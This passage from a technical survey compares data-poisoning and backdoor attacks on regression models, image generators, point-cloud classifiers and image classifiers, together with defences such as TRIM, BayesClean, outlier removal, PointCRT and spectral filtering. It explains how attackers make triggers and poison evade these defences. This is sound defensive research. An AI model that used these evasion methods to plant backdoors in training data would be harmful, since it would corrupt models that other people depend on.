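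Spreading small changes over many labels is an attractive strategy against least squares, because the estimates depend linearly on the labels when the features are fixed. In a dataset of 1,000 samples, raising 10 labels by 10 each has the same effect on the average label as raising 100 labels by 1 each: it goes up by 0.1. If s = 1, each of the 10 labels moves by ten standard deviations, but most of the 100 would pass for ordinary noise.

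### TRIM, Huber and SEVER

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested this attack against three defences. TRIM fits a model, keeps the samples with the smallest errors, refits on those and repeats. Huber regression keeps every sample but penalises large errors less steeply than least squares does, so outliers have less influence. SEVER examines each sample's gradient, which shows how that sample would change the model's parameters. Much like the spectral signature test of Tran and colleagues, it finds the direction in which the gradients vary most and removes samples with extreme values along it.

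The four datasets covered loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances. Each had between 253 and 9,868 training samples, of which the attacker poisoned up to 45%. The researchers measured each defence by its gain, the percentage by which it reduced the model's error on test data. A negative gain means the model would have done better without the defence.

The defences often had negative gains, meaning that they increased the error. Even when the attacker aimed only to cause damage, some defences helped only at low poisoned fractions, for example below 15%, and increased the error above that. At α = 0.1, most defences increased it. Huber regression did poorly on every dataset except the appliances dataset. Results for small neural networks were broadly similar, though on the loan data the defences generally did worse for the networks than for linear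 regression.

A filter that removes the samples with the largest errors can discard clean data and keep the poison. Suppose that 20% of a dataset is poison lying exactly s from the clean line, and that the clean residuals are Gaussian. Clean samples further out than s make up about 25% of the whole dataset, so a filter that removed the 20% of samples with the largest errors would remove only clean ones, even if it knew the true line and the exact amount of poison. In practice the poison also pulls the fitted line towards itself, which makes its errors look smaller. In one synthetic example, TRIM rejected several genuine samples and none of the poisoned ones, and its line was further from the clean line than the unprotected model's.

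The size of the losses depends partly on the settings. The filters removed 40% of the samples regardless of how much poison there was, so with no poison they would have removed 40% of the clean data. The gain is also relative to the error of the unprotected model, which is smaller when the attacker is more cautious. A negative gain at α = 0.1 therefore doesn't mean that the cautious attack did more damage overall than the aggressive one. The gain is calculated from the final model's error, so it measures neutralisation. The synthetic examples provide the direct evidence about which samples a filter caught.

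### BayesClean

TRIM and similar filters assume that poisoned samples have larger errors than clean ones. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that this assumption fails beyond some poisoned fraction, because the poison has shifted the model so far that it fits the poisoned samples better than the clean ones. In a synthetic example, TRIM began to miss poisoned samples at a poisoned fraction of about 24%, even though the researchers had given it the exact number of poisoned samples.

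The BayesClean defence uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a standard deviation as well as a value. The standard deviation combines an estimate of the noise in the data with the uncertainty about the model's parameters. BayesClean accepts samples close to the predicted value, flags those at a moderate distance for inspection and rejects those further away. When poison conflicts with the clean data, the noise estimate rises, which widens the band of acceptable values. The defender doesn't have to guess the poisoned fraction or supply a trusted dataset.

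BayesClean outperformed the other defences most clearly when the attacker had poisoned more than about 20% to 30% of the samples, including when the attack took detection into account. In the synthetic example, it still filtered out the poison at 30%. Against aggressive attacks that poisoned a low fraction of the samples, it did about as well as the other defences. DUTI, a defence that uses a small set of trusted samples, also did well, except on the Boston data. For neural networks, BayesClean was competitive in most cases, but several gains were negative.

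BayesClean also filters strictly. In these experiments, the inner band extended half a standard deviation from the prediction, and the researchers rejected the flagged samples along with the distant ones. Only about 38% of a Gaussian distribution lies within half a standard deviation of its mean, so a filter with a symmetric band of that width would discard most of a clean dataset. This may be acceptable for a linear model with thousands of samples and a few dozen features, but it would be a problem where data is scarce.

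### Changing how features occur together

The replaced inputs in Russo's example kept their distribution but lost their connection with the states. In *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) make a similar change to training data for image generators. Their attacker changes how often two chosen features occur together without changing how common each one is.

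For two yes-or-no features, let the shares of samples with neither feature, only the second, only the first, and both be a, b, c and d. The attacker changes them to

a + ε, b − ε, c − ε, d + ε.

The share with the first feature is still c + d, since (c − ε) + (d + ε) = c + d. The share with the second feature is also unchanged. The features occur together more often if ε is positive and less often if it is negative.

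Mohus and colleagues give an example from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labelled features. The last column uses their formula with ε at its maximum of 0.29.

| High cheekbones | Male | Clean share | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 26% | 55% |
| No | Yes | 29% | 0% |
| Yes | No | 32% | 3% |
| Yes | Yes | 13% | 42% |

The attack leaves the share of photographs showing high cheekbones at 45% and the share showing men at 42%, but it raises the correlation between the two features from about −0.25 to 0.94.

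This attack replaces 70,170 photographs, or 58% of the training set, with different ones. Both k and the typical row of Δ are therefore very large, but as with the swapped dog photographs earlier, a filter that examines samples one at a time has little to detect. A search for duplicates could reveal the attack, though. The replacements came from a held-out fifth of the collection, about 40,000 photographs, so an attack on this scale would have to use some of them more than once.

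Mohus and colleagues rank attacks by the information about the clean data that a simple detector would need. If an attack changes the number of samples, the original number is enough. If it changes how common a feature is, the detector needs the clean rate of each feature. Detecting associative poisoning requires the clean rate of every pair of features. They consider this impractical, but by their own formula the work grows only with the square of the number of features. Forty labelled features have 780 pairs, which a computer can count quickly. In the CelebA example, a defender who knew that 13% of clean photographs had both features would easily notice a rise to 42%, since the sampling error is about 0.1 percentage points. It is harder to obtain trustworthy clean rates and to deal with features that nobody has labelled.

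The generators learned the altered associations. The researchers trained ten clean and ten poisoned models for each combination, using two generators, Diffusion-GAN and DDPM-IP, and a second dataset of food photographs with their recipes. They then labeled the generated images with classifiers. The table gives the average correlation between the two features in those images.

| Feature pair | Generator | Clean | Poisoned |
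|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth, lipstick | Diffusion-GAN | 0.131 | 0.483 |
| Open mouth, lipstick | DDPM-IP | 0.018 | 0.201 |
| High cheekbones, male | Diffusion-GAN | −0.135 | 0.440 |
| High cheekbones, male | DDPM-IP | −0.063 | 0.161 |
| Olive oil, eggs | Diffusion-GAN | −0.143 | −0.117 |
| Vanilla extract, baking soda | Diffusion-GAN | 0.000 | 0.275 |

All six changes were statistically significant, though the change for olive oil and eggs was tiny. In another experiment on the open-mouth and lipstick pair, the effect became significant once the attacker controlled more than 10% of the data. Results for continuous features were weaker. When the researchers altered the associations between the average amounts of red, green and blue in each image, only one of the six attacks on Diffusion-GAN had a significant effect at the 5% level. On DDPM-IP, an attack meant to strengthen the link between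 green and blue weakened it.

Mohus and colleagues also report that the attack did not significantly change how common each yes-or-no feature was in the generated images. This is weaker evidence of stealth than the proof about the training data, because the rates varied so much between models that the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. Across ten clean and ten poisoned models, the share of generated faces with high cheekbones ranged from 6% to 51%.

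The researchers propose a defence that measures the association between every pair of labelled features, flags the strongest ones, and resamples the data until those pairs are independent. They did not test it, and they acknowledge that it could remove a lot of useful data. Genuine features are often associated, sometimes more strongly than the pair an attacker has altered. If vanilla extract and baking soda often appeared together in a recipe dataset, a defender without clean data would have to decide whether this was due to an attacker or to a large number of cake recipes.

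## Measured distances and defence results for point clouds

Li and colleagues bounded the movement of their poisoned point clouds, hoping to avoid detection. Other researchers have since measured the Chamfer distance between clean and poisoned clouds for several attacks and tested the same attacks against several defences. If a small distance helps an attack withstand defences, the attacks with the smallest distances should withstand them best.

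### Two defences that neutralise and two that detect

In statistical outlier removal, the defender calculates each point's average distance to a fixed number of its nearest neighbours, then deletes the points whose average is unusually large. Scanners produce stray points, so many pipelines include this step as routine cleaning. *STONE* (Shan, Lian and Wang, 2025) lists it among defences that remove poisoned samples before training, but it removes individual points, not whole clouds, so a cloud that loses its trigger stays in the training set with the attacker's label.

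Random rotation of the training clouds, like outlier removal, treats clean and poisoned clouds the same way. Both defences can neutralise a trigger but do not detect it.

PointCRT tries to detect poisoned samples. It assumes that a strong trigger keeps working when the sample around it is corrupted. The defender corrupts each cloud to varying degrees and records how the model's predictions change. A classifier then flags the clouds whose predictions are abnormally stable. FLARE, which also works on other kinds of data, collects abnormal activity from all the hidden layers of the trained network, divides the training samples into two clusters, and flags the more stable cluster as poisoned.

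None of the four defences measures how far a cloud is from its clean counterpart, which the defender doesn't have.

### Three triggers on ModelNet10

Gao, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud*, designed an attack, IRBA, to withstand outlier removal and rotation. It bends the object smoothly instead of turning it as a whole or adding points. A point x moves to

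M(x − c(x)) + c(x),

where M is a fixed rotation and rescaling, and c(x) is a weighted average of several anchor points on the object, with more weight on those near x. If c(x) were the same everywhere, the whole object would turn and grow about one centre. Because it varies, each part of the object turns about its own centre, and no single rotation can undo the change.

Gao and colleagues compared IRBA with the two triggers from *PointBA*. They poisoned 10% of the training samples, changed their labels to the target class, and let the ball make up 1% of the points in a cloud. For outlier removal they set k to 30 and deleted the 100 most isolated points in each training cloud. The random rotations were of up to 20° about the vertical axis. These are the results for PointNet++ on ModelNet10:

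| | Ball | 10° rotation | IRBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamfer distance × 100 | 1.16 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Success, no defence | 100% | 98.3% | 98.1% |
| Success, outlier removal | 17.2% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| Success, outlier removal and random rotation | 11.7% | 8.4% | 96.6% |
| Human suspicion (1 to 5) | 4.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

With outlier removal alone, attacks with smaller distances survived better. This no longer held when random rotation was added. The rotation trigger had the smallest distance, about a quarter of IRBA's, but its success rate fell to 8.4%, while IRBA's barely changed. Results with both defences were similar across four networks and three datasets, with success rates of 73–99% for IRBA, 6–30% for the ball trigger and 4–15% for the rotation trigger.

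IRBA's success rate fell to 47.5% when Gao and colleagues applied preprocessing that combined random rotation about all three axes, rescaling, shifting, deletion of points and jitter. The rotation accounted for about half of that drop. They also considered a defender who knows how IRBA works but not its settings, and who applies the same kind of bending, with random settings, to all the training clouds. IRBA then succeeded between 55% and 91% of the time, depending on the range of the random settings.

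How well random rotation defends against a rotation trigger depends heavily on the range of the rotations. In a separate test of the 10° trigger, Gao and colleagues found that the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time with random rotations between 0° and 10°, 11.7% with rotations up to 20°, and 3.4% with rotations over the full circle. The difference is probably due to overlap between clean and poisoned clouds. With the narrowest range, clean clouds end up between 0° and 10° and poisoned ones between 10° and 20°, so the network can still tell them apart. With rotations up to 20°, clean clouds cover 0° to 20° and greatly outnumber the poisoned ones at 10°. Li and colleagues had already found that random rotation works against their rotation trigger only when both rotations are about the same axis.

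Outlier removal also lowered clean accuracy, from 93.2% to 84.4% for the network trained on ball-poisoned data but only from 93.2% to 92.9% for the IRBA network. The larger loss probably occurs because, once the balls are gone, a tenth of the training set consists of ordinary-looking objects with the wrong label. Those labels may also explain part of the remaining 17.2% success rate, since a network trained on them will sometimes predict "table" without any trigger. A detector that discarded the whole sample would avoid this problem.

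### Conflicting results for outlier removal

Li and colleagues had reported that outlier removal had almost no effect on their ball trigger. The attack's success rate fell only when they raised k to 20, and then by about 8%. This seems hard to reconcile with a fall from 100% to 17.2%. *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a third test, with a result in between.

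| Test | Points in the ball | Neighbours (k) | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | at most 51 | up to 20 | down by about 8% |
| Gao and colleagues | about 10 | 30 | 100% to 17.2% |
| Feng and colleagues | about 31 | 60 | 98.9% to 46.5% |

A likely explanation is the number of neighbours the filter uses relative to the number of points in the ball. If Li and colleagues' ball had more than 20 points, the 20 nearest neighbours of each point could all be in the ball. Since the ball has a radius of only 0.05, those neighbours would be very close, and the point would look as if it lay in a dense part of the object. In a ball of ten points, each point has only nine neighbours within the ball, so at least 21 of its 30 nearest must lie elsewhere. If the ball stands apart from the object, these distant neighbours raise the average distance and the filter deletes the point. A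 defender therefore needs k, the number of neighbours, to be larger than the number of points in the biggest cluster an attacker is likely to add.

The tests also differed in how many points were removed and when. Gao and colleagues deleted 100 points from every cloud, ten times as many as the ball contained, and did so before training, so the network rarely saw a ball. Feng and colleagues cleaned only the test inputs of a network that had already learned the trigger, and it may have responded to whatever part of the ball remained. Their threshold was half a standard deviation above the average, which would remove about 31% of the points if the neighbour distances were Gaussian. They list the same clean accuracies with and without outlier removal, so their results don't show how deleting this many points affects clean accuracy.

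Deleting points at random is much less effective. When Gao and colleagues used it alone, the ball trigger still succeeded 100% of the time.

### Five attacks on ModelNet40

Feng and colleagues designed their attack, SPBA, to keep distances small. It shifts existing points slightly, in a learned pattern, on the patches of the surface where the curvature varies most, because people are less likely to notice distortion there. On average it moves 452 of the 1,024 points in a cloud. That count is far higher than for a ball, but the Chamfer distance is much smaller. IBAPC, an earlier attack, applies a learned pattern to the whole cloud.

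The researchers poisoned 10% of ModelNet40 and compared SPBA and IBAPC with a ball, a 10° rotation and IRBA. The distances in the table are averages over four networks. The results for outlier removal and rotation come from PointNet++, and those for FLARE come from DGCNN.

| Attack | Chamfer × 100 | Human suspicion (1 to 5) | Success, outlier removal | Success, random rotation | Poison flagged by FLARE |
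|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPBA | 0.11 | 1.53 | 97.4% | 98.2% | 29.8% |
| IBAPC | 0.15 | 2.76 | 95.1% | 95.9% | 38.0% |
| Ball | 0.41 | 4.79 | 46.5% | 99.0% | 56.9% |
| 10° rotation | 0.53 | 3.33 | 95.5% | 7.7% | 62.0% |
| IRBA | 1.85 | 4.05 | 97.3% | 97.7% | 48.0% |

A rank correlation measures how well one ordering of the attacks matches another, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. To calculate it, rank the five attacks by distance and by some other measure, take the difference d between each attack's two ranks, and compute

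1 − 6·Σd² / (5 × (5² − 1)).

For distance and human suspicion, the squared differences add up to 6, which gives a correlation of 0.7. The correlation between distance and FLARE's detection rate is also 0.7. So attacks with smaller distances tended to look less suspicious to people and to escape FLARE more often. The correlation between distance and success is −0.1 after outlier removal and −0.3 after random rotation. We would expect negative values if small distances helped, but these are close to zero.

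With only five attacks, a correlation of 0.7 or more would occur about 12% of the time if their order were random. The comparison also mixes attackers with different powers. Feng and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the training process for SPBA and IBAPC, the two attacks with the smallest distances, while the other three need only poisoned data. Among those three, distance has a correlation of −0.5 with both human suspicion and detection by FLARE. Three attacks can't establish a trend, but the positive correlations clearly depend on including SPBA and IBAPC.

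Outlier removal and rotation each had a large effect on only one attack. Outlier removal halved the success of the ball, which adds an isolated cluster of points, and rotation defeated the trigger that is itself a rotation. The other attacks lost little under either defence, including IRBA, which had by far the largest distance. The form of the trigger predicts these results much better than its size.

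Feng and colleagues rotated clouds randomly by at most 10°, a range in which Gao and colleagues' rotation trigger still worked 97.5% of the time. If Feng and colleagues rotated clouds in both directions, clean and poisoned orientations would have overlapped more, which may explain the difference.

PointCRT gave a different ranking again. Feng and colleagues score it by the area under the curve, the chance that the detector rates a random poisoned sample as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would score 50%. PointCRT scored 97.5% against the ball, 92.9% against IBAPC and 77.8% against the rotation. Only the rotation was harder for it to detect than SPBA. PointCRT detected IBAPC much more reliably than the rotation, even though IBAPC's Chamfer distance was less than a third of the rotation's.

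The rotation trigger's advantage may come from its fragility. PointCRT checks for predictions that withstand corruption, and a trigger that stops working when the cloud turns slightly doesn't produce them consistently. The same fragility makes the trigger easy to neutralise. An attacker who makes a trigger more robust to preprocessing may therefore make it easier for a detector like PointCRT to find, whether or not the distance changes.

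FLARE's results are hard to interpret because Feng and colleagues give the share of poisoned samples it flagged but not the share of clean ones. A detector that flagged 30% of all samples at random would catch about 30% of the poisoned ones, about the same share that FLARE caught with SPBA.

### How the measurements depend on the set-up

The two studies give different distances for the same kinds of trigger. Both used ModelNet40 with 1,024 points per cloud, and both used a 10° rotation about the vertical axis.

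| Chamfer × 100, ModelNet40 | Ball | 10° rotation | IRBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.14 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Feng and colleagues | 0.41 | 0.53 | 1.85 |

The ball has the largest distance in one study and the smallest in the other. The rotation and IRBA distances are both roughly four times as large in Feng and colleagues' study, which a difference in scale or formula could explain. Doubling the size of every cloud, for example, quadruples a squared Chamfer distance.

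The ball's measured distance moved in the opposite direction, even though Feng and colleagues used three times as many points for it. They also centred it at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) instead of (0.05, 0.05, 0.05). Position matters because each added point contributes its distance to the nearest clean point, so a ball close to the surface adds little. In both studies, outlier removal weakened the ball more than any other trigger, whether its distance was the largest or the smallest. The agreement between distance and survival in Gao and colleagues' outlier-removal results therefore looks like a coincidence.

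How suspicious people are of the samples also depends on how the study is set up. Each study asked 20 people to score, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that samples had been modified. Gao and colleagues mixed poisoned samples with clean ones. Feng and colleagues' participants all studied computer science, and they saw a clean reference next to the five poisoned versions of the same object.

| Suspicion score | Ball | 10° rotation | IRBA |
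|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, three datasets | 4.8–4.9 | 1.7–2.8 | 1.4–2.4 |
| Feng and colleagues | 4.79 | 3.33 | 4.05 |

The ball is obvious with or without the original for comparison. A slight turn or a smooth distortion is much easier to notice next to the original, which probably explains why the other two scores rose. People checking a real dataset seldom have the original, so the lower scores are probably closer to what an attacker would face.

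Chamfer distance predicted the suspicion scores fairly well in Gao and colleagues' study. Ranking the attacks by distance gave the same order as ranking them by suspicion on ModelNet40 and on ShapeNetPart, where IRBA had both the smallest distance and the lowest score. On ModelNet10, the rotation had a smaller distance than IRBA but a higher suspicion score.

Other measures of size can be misleading. Shan and colleagues argue that a ball of radius 0.05 has minimal visual impact because it fills only about 0.052% of the box around the cloud. They also judge that the ball trigger stays stealthy when its settings change and that IRBA does not. But participants in both human studies found the ball more suspicious than IRBA and gave the ball close to the maximum score.

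### Smaller distances within one attack

Attacks differ in the form of their changes as well as the size, so varying the strength of a single attack isolates the effect of size better than comparing different attacks. When a single attack is varied this way, a smaller distance usually means a lower success rate. SPBA's training includes a penalty on how far points move. When Feng and colleagues raised the weight of this penalty from 0.1 to 2, the Chamfer distance on PointNet++ fell to a ninth of its previous value, and the success rate fell from 99.4% to 92.7%. Gao and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they made IRBA's distortion smoother. These tests didn't include a defence, so they don't show whether a smaller distance helps an attack get past one.

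The distance also depends on how the shifts are spread over the cloud. With one altered patch, SPBA had a Chamfer distance of 0.017 on the × 100 scale. With 16 patches, the distance fell to 0.011 and the success rate rose from 97.4% to 98.0%. With 32 patches, which covered nearly all the points, the distance was 0.012. An attack that moves more points can therefore have a smaller Chamfer distance, as long as it moves each point less.

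A similar trade-off appears in networks that rebuild shapes instead of classifying them. In *Information Blackhole*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) poisoned autoencoders, which compress a point cloud and then reconstruct it, so that a triggered input would produce a shape the attacker chose. With a weak IRBA distortion, the network tended to reconstruct the original object. As the distortion grew, the output moved towards the attacker's shape.

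Yang and colleagues trained their networks with jitter and random rotation about the vertical axis. Under the standard form of the attack, the ball trigger gave outputs closer to the target than IRBA did on all three datasets. On ModelNet10, the average Chamfer distance from the target was 0.0015 for the ball and 0.0044 for IRBA. This agrees with Feng and colleagues' results for classifiers, where rotation and jitter hardly affected the ball. In those results, jitter reduced IRBA's success rate to 90.0%, while the ball's was 98.7%.

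### A trigger that leaves the coordinates unchanged

Some point clouds store extra features besides positions, such as how strongly each point reflected a laser scanner's beam or, in computer-made models, which way the surface faces. In *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds*, Ning, Xie and colleagues (2024) put their trigger in these features. Their attack, SRBA, adds the same shift to the features of a subset of points. It shifts reflection intensity on KITTI, a collection of scans from a car, and surface directions on ModelNet.

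An attack that changes only the extra features moves no points, so a Chamfer or Hausdorff distance calculated from coordinates is exactly zero. If Δ contains only coordinates, its count, radius and norms are also zero, as they are when an attacker only flips labels. If Δ also has columns for the extra features, the same attack has a positive size.

Ning and colleagues measured deviation with the Wasserstein distance, which is based on the least movement needed to turn one set of points into another. SRBA's distances are not zero, so their calculation must include the extra features. They poisoned 5% of the training data and applied preprocessing during training. The last column of the table adds rotation about all axes, rescaling, shifting, deletion of points and jitter to the earlier steps. MirrorAttack passes each cloud through a reconstruction network, whose distortions serve as the trigger.

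| KITTI, PointNet | Wasserstein distance | Success, no defence | Success, outlier removal | Success, outlier removal and rotation | Success, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° rotation | 1.17 | 62.8% | 61.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| SRBA | 2.53 | 98.7% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| MirrorAttack | 2.67 | 86.1% | 75.4% | 75.9% | 3.8% |
| Ball | 5.05 | 99.9% | 0.03% | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| IRBA | 6.03 | 74.3% | 70.8% | 70.7% | 21.6% |

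SRBA and MirrorAttack have almost the same distance, but applying all seven preprocessing steps left SRBA intact and nearly eliminated MirrorAttack. IRBA, which has the largest distance, survived second best, and the attack with the smallest distance did worst. SRBA survived because the steps act only on the positions of points, not on their reflection intensity. The preprocessing also reduced the SRBA network's accuracy on clean inputs from 86.5% to 80.4%.

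SRBA is the smallest attack possible when measured by coordinates, but its default trigger had the largest Wasserstein distance on both ModelNet datasets, at about 2.9 compared with at most 1.4 for the other attacks. A weaker version of the trigger reduced this distance to 0.73 and still succeeded more than 92% of the time.

Ning and colleagues also tested detectors. STRIP overlays a suspect cloud with clean ones and flags it if the prediction hardly changes. It detected the ball but missed SRBA, because the overlay disrupted SRBA's trigger, so the predictions varied as they would for a clean cloud. The spectral signature test of Tran and colleagues didn't clearly separate 500 SRBA samples from 3,000 clean ones either.

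The researchers then tested a defender who knows that the trigger is in the extra features and adds random noise to them during training. SRBA still succeeded 73–84% of the time when it altered between 200 and 800 points per cloud, but its success fell to 39% on ModelNet10 and 33% on KITTI when it altered all 1,024. Ning and colleagues conclude that the defence is ineffective, which seems too strong when every point is altered. The pattern resembles the one for rotation. A shift applied to only some points separates them from the rest, but a shift applied to every point may be hard to distinguish from random variation in the whole cloud's features.

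A simpler defence is to leave reflection intensity out of the model's input, if the defender can do without it. This would remove the KITTI trigger completely, but the model would lose whatever accuracy the feature adds.

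## Small pixel changes in poisoned images

Pixel values are essential to an image classifier, unlike reflection intensity, which a point cloud network can do without. Attackers who hide poison in images have to alter pixel values, and they usually try to keep the changes too small to see. Some add a penalty that grows with the distance from the original image. Others set a hard limit on how much any pixel value may change.

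### A penalty on distance

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used a penalty. Their attacker wants a classifier to put one particular test image t, the target, in the wrong class. The attacker takes an image b that really belongs to that class and searches for an image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

Here f(x) is the network's internal representation of x just before classification. The first term is small when x and the target have similar representations. The second is small when x looks like b, so a person would still give it b's label. The weight β sets the balance between them.

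A penalty on pixel distance discourages large changes but doesn't set a maximum. In one dimension, suppose moving the pixels by s moves the representation by g·s towards the target, which starts a distance D away. The attacker minimises (D − gs)² + βs², and the best choice is s = gD/(g² + β). With D = 10, β = 0.25 and g = 10, the attacker moves the pixels by about 1 and closes almost the whole gap. With g = 1, the attacker moves them by 8 and still leaves a gap of 2. The same β can therefore produce very different pixel distances, depending on how strongly the network amplifies the change.

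Shafahi and colleagues first attacked a network already trained on ImageNet, which contains more than a million labelled photographs. They retrained only its last layer, to tell dogs from fish, on 900 images of each plus one poisoned image. They repeated this with each of 1,099 test images as the target, and the attack succeeded every time. Overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. A version that replaced the penalty with a hard limit of 2/255 on the change to each pixel value also succeeded every time. The conditions suited the attack, though, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit almost any labels, including the poisoned image's label.

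When Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer, the attack failed with a single poisoned image. They then used about 50 poisoned images and blended a copy of the target into each at 30% opacity. With a bird as the target and dogs as the poisoned images, this succeeded about 60% of the time. The blended image replaces b in the formula, so the penalty does not count the blending, even though blending can change the image much more than the changes the penalty does count. A pixel that is black in the original and white in the target brightens by 0.3 of the full range, or about 76 of the 255 brightness steps.

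### A hard limit on every pixel value

With a hard limit on pixel changes, the attacker brings the image back within the limit after each step of the search. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100 and the limit is 8. If a step takes the value to 111, the attacker reduces it to 108. This operation, called projection, ensures that the finished image stays within the limit for any network.

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) uses projection in another attack on a single target image. A network learns by repeatedly adjusting its parameters along a gradient, the direction in which the error on the training samples changes fastest. If the attacker could add the target to the training data with the wrong label, the target's gradient would train the network to make the mistake. The attack instead alters correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient points in nearly the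 same direction.

One attack allowed pixel changes of up to 8/255 in 0.1% of ImageNet, or about 1,300 images. With half as many altered images, it still succeeded in eight of ten trials on ResNet-18, a standard image network. Success varied widely by network. In a CIFAR-10 benchmark with the same pixel limit and 1% of the images altered, the attack succeeded in 45% of cases on ResNet-18 but only 8% on VGG11. The researchers raised the limit to 32/255 to attack a commercial service, Google's Cloud AutoML, which gave the attacker's label as its top answer in one of five runs.

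In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) wanted to let people post photographs that nobody could use to train a model. Their method changes each image to make the model's error on it as small as possible, which leaves little error to reduce by learning the image's real content. They projected every change back to within 8/255. When they altered the whole CIFAR-10 training set, ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images fell from about 95% to 20%. When they altered only 40% of the training set, accuracy was 93.1%, slightly higher than the 92.6% from training on the clean 60% alone.

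| Attack | Limit | Training data altered | Claim about visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, last layer retrained | Penalty, or 2/255 | 1 of 1,801 images | Visually indistinguishable |
| Shafahi and colleagues, all layers retrained | Penalty, after a 30% blend | About 50 images | Often hard to recognise |
| Geiping and colleagues | 8/255 to 32/255 | 0.1% of ImageNet, 1% of CIFAR-10 | Nearly imperceptible |
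| Huang and colleagues | 8/255 | Up to 100% | Imperceptible |

None of these claims is based on a test with human observers. Shafahi et al. and Geiping et al. print examples for the reader to judge, and Huang et al. cite earlier research to support the view that people cannot see changes within 8/255.

The total size of the change also doesn't predict the harm well. With a limit of 8/255, altering 1,300 ImageNet photographs allows a Frobenius norm of up to about 440, while altering all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images allows only about 390, because ImageNet photographs are much larger. Yet the ImageNet attack changes the prediction for one image, while the CIFAR-10 attack leaves a classifier almost useless.

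### How a network amplifies a small change

The pixel distance between two images limits the distance between their representations, but the limit can be very loose. In the inequality

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖,

L is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. A simple network multiplies its input by a matrix, sets negative results to zero, and repeats this in the next layer. Setting negative numbers to zero never moves two points further apart, and multiplying by a matrix stretches the distance between them by at most a factor of the matrix's spectral norm. So L is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms.

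This product can grow quickly. If ten layers each stretch distances by at most a factor of 2, together they stretch them by at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by up to 1.74, so its representation could in principle move by almost 1,800. Few changes come near this maximum, because a change has to lie along the most-stretched direction of every layer in turn. Random noise seldom does, but an attacker who optimises the change searches for directions that the network amplifies.

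The attack on the dog and fish classifier shows this amplification. Shafahi and colleagues generally stopped altering an image once its representation was less than 3 units from the target's, a threshold they took from the smallest distance between any two training images. The altered picture still looked like a dog, but the network represented it almost exactly like a particular fish. A defender with the same pre-trained network could look for images labelled "dog" whose nearest neighbours are nearly all fish, and keeping the pixel change small would not help the attacker pass that check.

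A defender who waited until after training might find less evidence of poisoning. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers with one poisoned image, the early layers learned to distinguish it from the target, and the poisoned image's representation moved back among those of its own class. With 50 poisoned images, the target's representation moved in among theirs instead. The misplaced image in the finished model is then the target, which a filter on the training data can't find because it isn't in the training set.

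### Separation in the representation

Tran and colleagues' spectral signature test works only if a shared trigger separates poisoned samples far enough from clean ones in the network's representation. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, confirmed this separation across a diverse set of published attacks.

They then designed attacks that reduce the separation. The attacker adds the trigger to some extra images but leaves their labels correct. The trigger no longer predicts the target class perfectly, so the network also has to keep using the ordinary content of each image. The attacker also varies the trigger between training samples and uses a stronger form at test time. Defences that rely on separation performed poorly against these attacks.

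The extra images raise both the count k and the Frobenius norm of Δ, so in this case the larger change to the dataset is harder to detect. They can also make the attack less reliable. Adap-Patch, an attack of this kind, almost never worked on Tiny-ImageNet.

An attacker can also make a fixed trigger harder to detect by choosing which images to put it on. In confidence-driven sampling, the attacker picks images that a clean model classifies with low confidence. These images lie near the boundary between classes, so training may not have to shift their features far to fit the attacker's label, and they may stand out less from the clean samples. If the trigger adds the same pattern to every image, the choice of images does not change k, r or any of the matrix norms.

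Every detector depends on some assumption about what poison looks like. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that finding backdoored samples is not a well-defined task without one. Some defences assume that poisoned samples separate from clean ones in the model's representation. Others assume that the trigger has a small Euclidean norm, and search for a small change that makes the model assign many images to the same class. This second kind of defence detects a trigger more easily when its norm is small.

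### Filtering Witches' Brew

Geiping and colleagues tested whether an outlier filter could remove their poisoned images. They altered 4% of CIFAR-10 with a limit of 16/255 and averaged the results over six runs.

| | Filter removes 10% | Filter removes 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images removed by the filter | 248 | 467 |
| Poisoned images removed by random choice | 200 | 400 |
| Clean images removed by the filter | 252 | 533 |

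The filter did better than chance, but not by enough to be useful. Removing 500 images at random would catch 200 poisoned ones, give or take about 10. The filter caught 248, which would still leave 88% of the poisoned images in the training set. The researchers also found that, in the network's representation, poisoned images lay about as far from the average of their class as clean images did. This attack works by matching gradients and does not need to move any image next to the target.

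The test was hard for the filter because all 2,000 poisoned images belonged to a single class of 5,000. They made up 40% of the class, and a group that large shifts the average from which the filter measures outliers. At the 1% budget of the main CIFAR-10 experiments, they would have made up 10%. The result is good evidence that this kind of filter fails against this attack, but it does not rule out detection by other means.

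The attack does leave a trace during training. The average gradient in a poisoned network stays positively aligned throughout with the gradient that would teach the network the wrong label for the target, whereas in a network trained on clean data it points away from that gradient. But calculating this alignment requires the target image, which a defender has no way of knowing.

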